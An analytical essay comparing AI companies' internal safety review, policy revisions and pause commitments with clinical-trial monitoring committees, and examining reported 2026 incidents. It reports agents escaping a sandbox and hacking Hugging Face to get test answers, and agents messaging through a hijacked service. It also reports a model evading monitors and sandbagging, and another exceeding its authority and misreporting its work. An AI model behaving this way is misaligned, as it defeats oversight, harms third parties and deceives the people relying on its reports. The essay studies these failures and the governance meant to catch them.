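Anthropic has moved away from reviews of individual models and towards a calendar, the opposite of OpenAI's version 2. In October 2024 it set comprehensive assessments to follow either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements made after a model's main training. The time limit had been three months, which Anthropic found forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

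Since February 2026 Anthropic has relied on its Risk Reports, which appear every three to six months regardless of releases. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026), each report describes the company's models as of a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic introduced the coverage date so that report writers would not have to add late changes in a hurry.

A model released just after a coverage date can wait a long time for its first Risk Report. Suppose a report covers the models in use on 1 July and is published on 31 July. A model released on 2 July might not be covered until the next report, which could come as late as 31 January, seven months later. Anthropic's separate analyses of markedly stronger models are meant to fill this gap. But Anthropic decides which models are strong enough to need one, so a series of modest improvements might not be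 analysed until the next scheduled report.

A calendar also has the disadvantage that, unlike Anthropic's old compute interval, it does not adjust when progress speeds up. In the policy's example of normal progress, effective compute grows ninefold in a year, so it quadruples about every seven and a half months. If progress doubled in speed, compute would quadruple in less than four months, and the old rule would automatically have required more frequent assessments. Between two Risk Reports six months apart, effective compute would grow threefold at the normal pace but ninefold at the faster one.

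Progress may already be close to that speed. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic can respond by publishing every three months instead of every six, but the policy does not require this.

### Reports of rushed testing

The *Washington Post* article of July 2024 about the GPT-4o launch party also reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressed to hurry their tests so that the model could launch in May. An anonymous member of the Preparedness team said that the tests had taken a single week, which was enough time to complete them, but that the schedule had been squeezed. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

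The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which was close to release, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and was confident in its methods. The Decoder noted that version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which emphasizes automated tests, appeared within days of the report.

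OpenAI's reply is partly persuasive. A computer can run a fixed set of tasks in hours, so a shorter test isn't necessarily a worse one. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some of its dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing. Automation would probably not help much with dangers that people discover by trying new approaches for weeks.

Anthropic's three-day delay on an evaluation in its first year under its policy was a much smaller lapse. The company said this and the other shortfalls it had found posed minimal risk. The delay probably made little difference to anyone's safety, but Anthropic could identify it because it had set itself a deadline. A review that starts only when a release approaches cannot be late in this sense, because the company can always call the testing complete on launch day.

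Much less is known about testing times for the 2026 models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish how many days its reviewers had with each model. OpenAI's review of Astra lasted more than three weeks after the first warning, but that does not show how long the SAG had to consider the final evidence.

Both companies have slowed down in other ways. OpenAI has held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and says that its new requirements slow the pace of releases. Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and recently paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times. But these delays do not necessarily mean more testing. Anthropic used much of the postponement to improve security and monitoring, and says that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

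ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused the company of putting growth and rapid model development ahead of safety. These are one side's allegations. If the case reaches trial, the evidence could include internal schedules showing how much time the testers had.

### Testing one checkpoint after another

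When a company is waiting to release a model, it often responds to a failed test by repairing the model and testing it again. This raises the chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, just as repeatedly testing an unchanged model does. If a test wrongly clears a dangerous model 10 percent of the time, and the company releases the first of up to five checkpoints that passes, the chance of releasing a dangerous model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. This assumes all five checkpoints are equally dangerous and the test's errors are independent.

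The real figure would usually be lower. Checkpoints of one model resemble each other, so a test that catches the danger in the first will often catch it in the others. If the test always gave every checkpoint the same result, the chance of a wrong clearance would stay at 10 percent. The engineers may also have made the later checkpoints safer, in which case a pass could be correct. An outsider who knew only that the fifth checkpoint had passed could not tell whether the engineers had fixed the model or the test had missed the danger.

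A developer could correct for the repeated attempts much as O'Brien and Fleming did for trials. To keep the total risk of wrongly clearing a dangerous model at 10 percent over five independent attempts, it would need a test that made this error only about 2 percent of the time. It could also use two different tests that each made the error 10 percent of the time, and require every checkpoint to pass both. If the two tests' errors were also independent, a dangerous checkpoint would pass both only 1 percent of the time, and the total risk over five attempts would be about 5 percent.

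Either correction requires the developer to count its failed attempts and decide in advance how many it will allow. Trial planners can do this because they know how long the trial should last, but engineers repairing a model rarely know how many versions they will need. The developer would therefore need a rule for what happens after the last permitted attempt, such as requiring a new set of tests that the engineers have never seen.

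OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Applying the same standard to a series of checkpoints could also help, because a bad result at one checkpoint would count against later passes until somebody had explained it.

### When a launch is waiting

The main argument for reviewing a model just before release is that reviewers can judge the version people will use. Its risk depends on its final training, its safeguards and who can access it, and some of these may not be settled a month earlier. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had run some of its safety tests on earlier checkpoints, and a former employee called it bad practice to release a different model from the one evaluated. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were basically identical to the released models. That may have been true, but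 OpenAI would not have needed to make this claim if it had run those tests on the final versions.

Tying review to releases saves effort, since a company may train many versions that it never releases. A fixed date can force reviewers to assess a model that is about to change, so their conclusions may soon be out of date.

A drawback of tying review to release dates is that everyone can see what another week of testing would delay. Engineers have finished their work, customers may have made plans, and a competitor may release first. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called his company's six-week postponement substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. A reviewer who wants more time has to weigh a possible danger against a loss that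 management can estimate fairly precisely.

Members of a DMC face less of this pressure at a routine meeting, partly because the product they are reviewing is not yet on sale. If they recommend continuing, the trial goes on as before, and if they want more data, they can usually get it while the trial runs. By contrast, many of the models covered by Anthropic's scheduled reports already have customers. An unfavourable conclusion could mean withdrawing a product people rely on, which may be even harder than postponing a release. It could also come late: if reports were six months apart and a serious flaw were equally likely to appear at any time between them, people would have been exposed to it for an average of three months by the next report.

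Amodei has proposed assessing risks earlier. According to Mathur, the legislation he recommended in November 2026 would require companies to do this before they began training a frontier model or using it internally. A company has less to lose by waiting at that point. But before training there would be no finished model to test, so reviewers would have to rely on forecasts and examine the model again before its release.

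A minimum waiting period also relieves the pressure, because reviewers do not have to ask for the time. Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry and said that Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time, according to The Straits Times. The wait is meant to slow the cycle in which models help build their successors, so it does not by itself guarantee any testing. Two weeks would be long enough to repeat many automated tests, but far too short to find dangers like those that took testers two months to find in GPT-4.

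## Can the company dissolve the body or rewrite its rules?

Anthropic introduced its 14-day waiting period by announcement and could presumably end it the same way. Most of the rules that protect reviewers at AI developers have this weakness, because the company bound by them also writes them. A drug company also helps write its own rules, but changing them is much harder once a trial has begun.

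### Changing the rules during a trial

A data monitoring committee (DMC) normally serves until its trial ends. The sponsor and the committee agree to the charter beforehand, so both would normally have to agree to change it. The committee could therefore refuse, for example, an amendment that stopped it from seeing deaths by treatment group.

Blinding gives additional protection, because a sponsor that doesn't know the interim results doesn't know which rule it would benefit from changing. It might loosen the limit on deaths when the drug's problem is liver failure.

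Removing a member is probably easier than changing the charter, because the sponsor usually appoints and pays the members. In most trials, the sponsor is not required to set up a committee. But the trial's protocol normally describes the committee, and an ethics board must approve changes to the protocol, so the sponsor could not abolish the committee without the board knowing. A dismissed member would also still know the results and could alert the FDA.

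It is unclear whether any sponsor has replaced a committee to escape its advice. A sponsor that did so would have little reason to publicise it, and could more simply wait until the trial ended and choose more agreeable members for the next one. AI developers' review bodies are more exposed because they judge one model after another. Management can change the body after an unwelcome decision, before it reviews the next model.

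### OpenAI's review bodies and research teams

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work many times. Some changes affected bodies that review decisions, and others affected teams that do research or give advice.

| Date | Body or team | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Review | OpenAI created it |
| December 2023 | Preparedness | Research | OpenAI gave it the job of evaluating dangerous capabilities |
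| May 2024 | Superalignment | Research | OpenAI dissolved it |
| May 2024 | Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Review | The board formed it, with the chief executive as a member |
| September 2024 | SSC | Review | The board reconstituted it without him |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | Advice | OpenAI dissolved it |
| October 2025 | SSC | Review | It became a committee of the OpenAI Foundation |
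| Early 2026 | Mission Alignment | Advice | OpenAI dissolved it |
| July 2026 | Preparedness | Research | OpenAI reportedly disbanded it, which the company denies |

OpenAI's first Safety and Security Committee (SSC) was hardly independent. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Forms Another Safety Committee After Dismantling Prior Team* (2024) lists the committee's leaders as the chief executive, Sam Altman, and three other directors, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. According to Carrier Management (2024), the company's chief scientist and head of security were also members. The committee's first task was to spend 90 days evaluating OpenAI's safety practices, for which several of its members were responsible.

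After that review, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the SSC would become an independent board committee led by Zico Kolter. OpenAI thus corrected the worst conflict of interest within four months. The committee is now also harder to abolish, because the October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware specify its powers. The SAG has no such protection, because it exists under a company policy that OpenAI could replace.

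The research and advisory teams had different jobs, so losing them affected review in different ways. Superalignment looked for ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. AGI Readiness advised on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of the work people do. Mission Alignment explained and promoted the company's mission. *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, a report by the Italian news agency Adnkronos, treats these closures as part of one long retreat from research on long-term risks. It notes that Jan Leike, who helped lead Superalignment, resigned in 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to "shiny" products.

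Leike's complaint is important evidence about OpenAI's priorities, but none of those three teams was formally responsible for preparing evidence for the SAG. That job belonged to the Preparedness team, which the first framework required to produce evaluations and monthly reports. Disbanding that team could therefore weaken the SAG even if the SAG's own rules stayed the same.

### Was the Preparedness team disbanded?

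The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) is Engadget's summary of the report. According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams had taken over responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February, stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

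OpenAI disputed this. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said in a statement that TNW added on 18 August to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carries the same statement. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report when TNW added the denial.

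In both accounts, the work continues and different senior people lead it in different subjects, an arrangement that TNW notes is not in dispute. The accounts disagree about whether these people still make up a team. OpenAI's statement shows that they have the same boss, but not whether they share staff or a budget, or who has taken over Scandinaro's former job. Some later coverage, including Constantin's article on the framework's rewriting, nevertheless treats the team's dissolution as a fact.

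Who writes the reports matters more for the SAG than what the team is called. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework did not specify who writes them, and OpenAI's statement did not settle the question. If the specialists work under the head of safety, they have some distance from the people who want to ship a model. But TNW also reports that OpenAI moved its safety organisation into research in July, so the head of safety may answer to someone responsible for building models.

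There is a reasonable case for spreading the work out. As TNW points out, colleagues can file warnings with a central risk team and then forget them, and specialists who sit beside the engineers may understand the models better. But nobody may then be responsible for noticing a danger that falls between two subjects, such as a model that uses hacking skills to obtain biological data. If a drug company moved its independent statisticians into the team running the trial, it would gain some of the same expertise, but its monitoring committee could no longer trust the statisticians' reports in the same way.

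The reorganisation looked especially bad because it came shortly after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the timing does not show that the two events were connected. In August, staff still recognised that Astra might have reached the Critical level, so the new arrangement did not prevent OpenAI from making a serious finding.

### Anthropic's changing policy

At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can object but has no veto. Anthropic must publish any new version, with a record of the differences, no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders aren't guaranteed advance notice.

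Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The table shows the changes since 2023 that most affected how much the policy restricts the company.

| Version | Date | Change | Restricts Anthropic more or less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Ended the board's advance approval of evaluations; added internal criticism and outside expert advice | Both |
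| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Less |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Removed more kinds of insider from the threats that its security must withstand | Less |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Dropped the implied commitment to pause alone; introduced Risk Reports | Both |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers | More |
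| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Gave fewer employees the unredacted Risk Report; required the company to disclose when it redacts the public one | Both |

Version 2.0 replaced the tests that the board had approved in advance with what Anthropic called an affirmative case, in which staff had to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. In one way this was stricter, since passing a fixed list of tests no longer cleared a model automatically. But the board could no longer decide, before anyone had seen the results, what would count as evidence.

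In the same version, Anthropic softened a rule about models that could copy themselves and operate without human help. That ability had automatically triggered stronger safeguards. After October 2024 it prompted only further evaluation and faster preparation, because Anthropic had concluded that the ability, at the level first considered, was not dangerous enough to need those safeguards.

Staff had also changed some tests before the policy was amended. In its review of the first year, Anthropic acknowledged that it had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy, which could be read as requiring an amendment first. The company thought the new tasks were better, and they may well have been. A data monitoring committee would still want to know that a test had been replaced before looking at its results.

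The timing of version 2.2 is harder to defend. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections against the theft of its models, had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. On 14 May 2025, the company widened the exception to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Eight days later, it first applied the standard when it released Claude Opus 4.

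Anthropic explained that the biological danger it had in mind required many people to have access to an unguarded model. It said they were more likely to get that access through a jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft by one of the few employees able to steal the model. The argument is sensible for that danger, but Anthropic could have made it a year earlier, when the standard was not about to apply to it.

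### The commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risks acceptable. This implied that it would pause if it couldn't put those measures in place in time. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that language.

The old commitment always allowed exceptions. As Williams and Freund explain, the first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," for example if a reckless bad actor seemed about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version had a much broader exception. Anthropic could lower its protections if another developer, even one that was not malicious, had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

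In version 3.4, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also wait if all the competitors with such models have strong protections and its own are weaker. Both promises depend on what Anthropic believes about its rivals, and the company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either promise applies.

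The same rewrite, version 3.0, replaced a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching with a much higher one. A model would cross the earlier threshold, called AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. Version 3.0 dropped that requirement too, two weeks after Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4.

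Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and its Risk Reports cover similar ground. The public therefore probably lost less information than one would expect from the rule change. But the change removed an obligation that would soon have applied whether or not management found it convenient.

Outsiders can also have trouble telling how much a new version changes. Anthropic said on its website that neither of the two updates to the text in version 3.1 significantly changed the substance. In the policy's changelog, however, it described the changes as mostly clarifications, with "some substantive changes" to the threshold for automated research.

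Anthropic can replace its RSO as well as change its policy. Sam McCandlish was RSO for the first year, before Jared Kaplan took over. Nothing suggests that Anthropic removed McCandlish for being too strict. But version 3.4 does not require the company to explain a change of officer, and a new officer would gain a say over both Risk Reports and future versions of the policy.

### OpenAI's two versions and the planned third

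OpenAI has published fewer versions of its Preparedness Framework. The first, a beta from December 2023, barred the release of any model whose risk score was still above "Medium" after safeguards.

In version 2, of April 2025, OpenAI abolished the Medium level and the scores given after safeguards were applied. This may make little difference in practice, because both versions allow a release if the safeguards are good enough, and version 2 calls for a separate report on whether they work. But OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the tracked categories and added the clause that lets it adjust its safeguards in response to a competitor's release.

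OpenAI announced another rewrite of its framework on 18 August 2026, when it already suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level. It said the framework no longer suited the systems it was building and, as Constantin reported, that outside organisations would help revise it. The company was therefore reconsidering its rules after seeing a particular model's results, which a trial's charter should prevent.

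In this case, keeping the old rules would have been worse. Version 2 had no published standard for safeguards at the Critical level, so OpenAI had to write one. OpenAI's first new measures were also demanding. Constantin estimates that monitoring requires roughly 20 percent more computing power, and OpenAI made it compulsory for reinforcement learning on its more capable models. Outsiders cannot judge the whole revision, including whether it gives the SAG more or less influence, until OpenAI publishes it.

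### The case for flexible rules

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post published on the day of its release. He expected some people to be upset about the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast." But he argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had said in the policy that it might revise important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He acknowledged that readers could easily have thought the promise was firmer.

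Anthropic mainly argues that one careful company cannot keep the world safe by stopping. If it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This argument is strongest when competitors are close behind and actually less careful. Every developer can make the same argument, however, and each may sincerely believe that it is more responsible than the rest.

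A second argument for softening the rules is that the company might then be more willing to admit what its models can do. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed a threshold could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic thought this gave it an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been reached. The example of DMCs offers some support for the argument, since they also report what they find and leave the decision to others. But DMC members can be frank mainly because they have little to lose from a bad result, and softening the rules does not give Anthropic's executives the same freedom.

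Critics reply that a promise protects no one if the company withdraws it as soon as it becomes hard to keep. A commitment to pause demands nothing of a company while its models are weak. People who relied on the commitment, including some who supported Anthropic or went to work there, expected the company to pause in exactly the situation where it has now reserved the right to go ahead. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the policy rests on trust because Anthropic can change it at any time.

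Williams and Freund started out closer to the critics and became more favourable as they studied the new version. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If it kept the promise and then used the escape clause, it would have a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They thought it better to drop the promise openly, and noted that the company had not lowered any protections already in place. But they regretted that it had not made more promises within its own control, such as requiring board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level.

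The dispute continued after the summer's incidents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, another of Mowshowitz's commentaries, describes an exchange in October 2026 in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, included version 3.0 in a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including its support for California's SB 53 and a delay to its Mythos model. Those decisions are good evidence that Anthropic's current leaders will sometimes accept a loss for safety, but weaker evidence that they would accept a much larger one or that their successors would do the same.

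A rule can have value even if the company can change it, and the critics go too far if they mean otherwise. Suppose Anthropic's policy still required a pause in some situation, and the RSO believed that the situation had arisen. A CEO who wanted to continue would have to ask the board to amend the policy and then publish the amendment, so employees, journalists and regulators would see what had happened. Without the rule, the CEO only has to persuade one colleague that the risk is acceptable.

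## What did the review bodies do during the 2026 incidents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Over the next three months OpenAI paused training twice, gave a model its first Critical rating, released that model, and held back the next one.

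These decisions are the best public test so far of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Several lost the company time and money, so they should show whether its reviewers can stop work that management wants to continue.

### Who knew before the breach?

A data monitoring committee (DMC) watches for harm while an experiment is running, whereas the SAG mostly judges a model after staff have tested it and written a report. In July the test itself caused the harm, so the first people who could have stopped it were engineers and security staff.

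OpenAI had several warnings, according to its technical report on the incident. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to the hacking evaluation. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over an internal software service, and they shut it down. The agents had also been using the service to exchange messages, but the incident response leaders did not yet know this or understand why it mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, four days before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

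OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It has promised to define which warning signs staff must report upwards and to clarify who may pause or end an activity, which suggests that this authority was not clear enough in July. Unlike the torcetrapib monitors, who had a preset limit on deaths, OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge for themselves how serious the agents' behaviour was.

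Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After another alarm on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found evidence that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible. They blocked the evaluation on 20 July, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage.

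### The promised review

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack, and said it was regularly briefing the SSC on the stricter controls it had introduced. Three days later, Fortune (2026) published a company statement that the SSC was overseeing the investigation. On 28 July, OpenAI added that it would take the completed review to the SSC and the SAG under its Preparedness Framework.

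In the technical report that followed in late August, OpenAI wrote that the investigation and repairs had been "subject to review through OpenAI's established safety governance processes." It then described the general duties of the SAG and the SSC. The passage includes no findings, recommendations or meeting dates from either body.

The SSC therefore knew about the incident within days, which is the best-documented role either body played in 2026. But being briefed does not mean it changed anything. Its power to halt releases (Fortune, 2025) would have been of little use in July, because the research model was never meant for release.

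### OpenAI's decisions from August to October

The table lists OpenAI's main decisions that summer and autumn, with the people or bodies mentioned in its announcements or in press reports. OpenAI does not attribute any of the decisions to the SAG, the SSC or the chief executive in these accounts.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Published reason | Who appears in the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Treat Astra as possibly Critical and pause work on it that lacks stronger security | Test results and expert assessments | Nobody by name |
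| 18 August | Announce a two-week training pause and keep the largest run on hold | The July breach and Astra's possible rating | The chief scientist, as a spokesman |
| 28 August | Restart the largest run | New safety and security requirements were in place | Nobody by name |
| 1 September | Rate Astra Critical and judge its safeguards sufficient | Further tests of its abilities and safeguards | Research staff, as spokespeople |
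| 3 September | Begin releasing Astra | Stronger safeguards and better behaviour in tests | Nobody by name |
| 25 September | Announce a pause in training and tool use for the most capable models | An agent in training had reached an outside chatbot | Nobody by name |
| 28 September | Confirm that GPT-6.1 Astra will not be released as planned | It exceeded its authority and misreported its work | The head of safety systems, as a spokesperson |

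The SAG probably took part in the 7 August decision, because OpenAI described the decision as a conclusion under the Preparedness Framework, which assigns such findings to the group. But OpenAI wrote only that "we" had reached the conclusion, which could mean management alone. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework also required the slowdown that followed the decision.

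OpenAI gave two reasons for the training pause, the Hugging Face breach and the evidence about Astra, but did not give the date the pause began. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which of the two prompted it.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, spoke to reporters before the announcement. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused part of its development over safety concerns, and that the company described its new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically." In September, OpenAI said it had paused to harden its training systems after the breach. The two statements are compatible, but a dated recommendation from the SAG would be much better evidence of what had worried the reviewers.

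Restarting the largest training run was arguably a harder test of internal review than stopping it. After a public disaster, a company has obvious reasons to stop. By late August OpenAI had a commercial reason to continue, and someone had to decide that the new requirements were strict enough and that the run met them. OpenAI did not say who decided this.

### The case for releasing Astra

OpenAI announced on 1 September that it had rated Astra Critical and that the model's safeguards were sufficient for release, a question on which the SAG normally advises. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, and the researcher Fouad Matin explained the rating to reporters.

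OpenAI had some good evidence for releasing Astra. In tests of whether the models could be tricked into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July breach. In a simulation based on that breach, Astra never tried to attack surrounding systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56 percent of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards.

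The evidence also had a serious weakness. On the day the release began, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and when testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation undetected. OpenAI was relying on such monitors as a second line of defence in case the model misbehaved.

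A careful reviewer could still have supported the release because Astra broke rules less often than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests, though those tests are less reassuring if a model can hide what it is doing. On 9 September, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, later found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks in its simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Without the SAG's recommendation, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the group had warned beforehand that the company's own tests might not generalise or had accepted them without question. Given the Institute's finding, a warning would be a good reason to trust the group's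 judgment, while unquestioning acceptance would suggest that it needed more outside help.

### The September pause

On 20 September an agent that was supposed to be training offline reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. If this was the most serious kind of alarm, the response took about five times as long as the 30 minutes OpenAI's August rules allowed.

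This response was still far better than the one in June, when staff let the evaluation continue. Stopping one run was an operational decision, but the company then paused training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models, a much more expensive step that management almost certainly had to approve.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, with its models cut off from the internet. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the company had used AI agents to look for weaknesses in the online connections it had kept for purposes such as logging. The agents found some limited way onto the internet through almost every one.

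The company has since made stopping a run less dependent on human judgment. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian report from November, describes a central system that can halt a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The monitor, itself an AI model, can trigger the stop. Every task a model performs as an agent must also have an approved safety case. If the SAG approves these cases, it now has a say before an experiment begins, which it seems to have lacked in July, but if research managers approve them, the people who want to run the experiment may also judge its safety.

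### GPT-6.1 Astra

Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as it had planned. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model had sometimes gone beyond what it was authorised to do in internal tests, and that it did not always give users an accurate account of the work it had done.

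Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that safety and alignment involve a trade-off. The new model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, which customers would have liked. But persistence can also lead a model to ignore the limits of its instructions. The research model behind the July breach had been trained to be highly persistent.

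This is the only decision in the table for which a safety official was the main public spokesperson. It was also expensive, since OpenAI had intended the model for ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Jain's explanation makes it likely that the safety staff's findings were decisive, but it does not show whether the SAG recommended withholding the model, the SSC ordered it, or Jain persuaded management directly. OpenAI has not permanently rejected the model. In November it said it was holding GPT-6.1 Astra back until it could meet its safety standards.

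### Anthropic's pauses

On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. At the end of the month, however, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

Both statements could be true if Anthropic paused the work as a precaution. But if those weeks immediately preceded the disclosure, some of the work was already paused when the company told Axios that its guardrails were enough.

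The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) may have had a say in these pauses, since the officer's duties include approving development decisions. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) normally have no vote on those decisions. But these rules are not evidence that the RSO asked for the pauses or even agreed with them. When Anthropic postponed its next training run that autumn, the public explanation came from the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

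### Did internal review stop the work?

One can read OpenAI's record as a success for internal review. Its staff found that Astra might be Critical before anyone outside the company could have known, and the company announced this within a day of reaching that conclusion. GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example, because no outsider had exposed its faults and a launch was only weeks away.

A less favourable reading is that OpenAI's management became cautious only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. Internal warnings in May, June and early July had not stopped the tests for long. By early August the attorneys general of 15 states had written to demand that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that led to the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra three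 days after it disclosed the September escape, when releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have been very hard to defend.

Outside pressure cannot explain everything OpenAI did. The company had blocked the evaluation that caused the breach before the states wrote, and nobody outside could have forced it to count a borderline result against Astra. The evidence best supports the view that the July breach made management more willing to listen and that the company's own tests gave it specific reasons to act.

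The people who ran those tests were separate from the SAG and the SSC. Good testers can persuade a worried chief executive without any formal review body. The 18 August announcement is equally consistent with the SAG asking for a two-week pause and getting it, or asking for two months and being refused by management.

A DMC's records would distinguish these cases. Its closed report, minutes and recommendation would show what the members saw and what they asked for, and the FDA could later compare their advice with what the sponsor did.

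OpenAI may have similar papers on Astra, but no regulator routinely reads them.

### Inquiries since October

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the July breach. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said the company told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but that he believed the real reason was his warnings about monitoring. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and denied punishing them for raising concerns.

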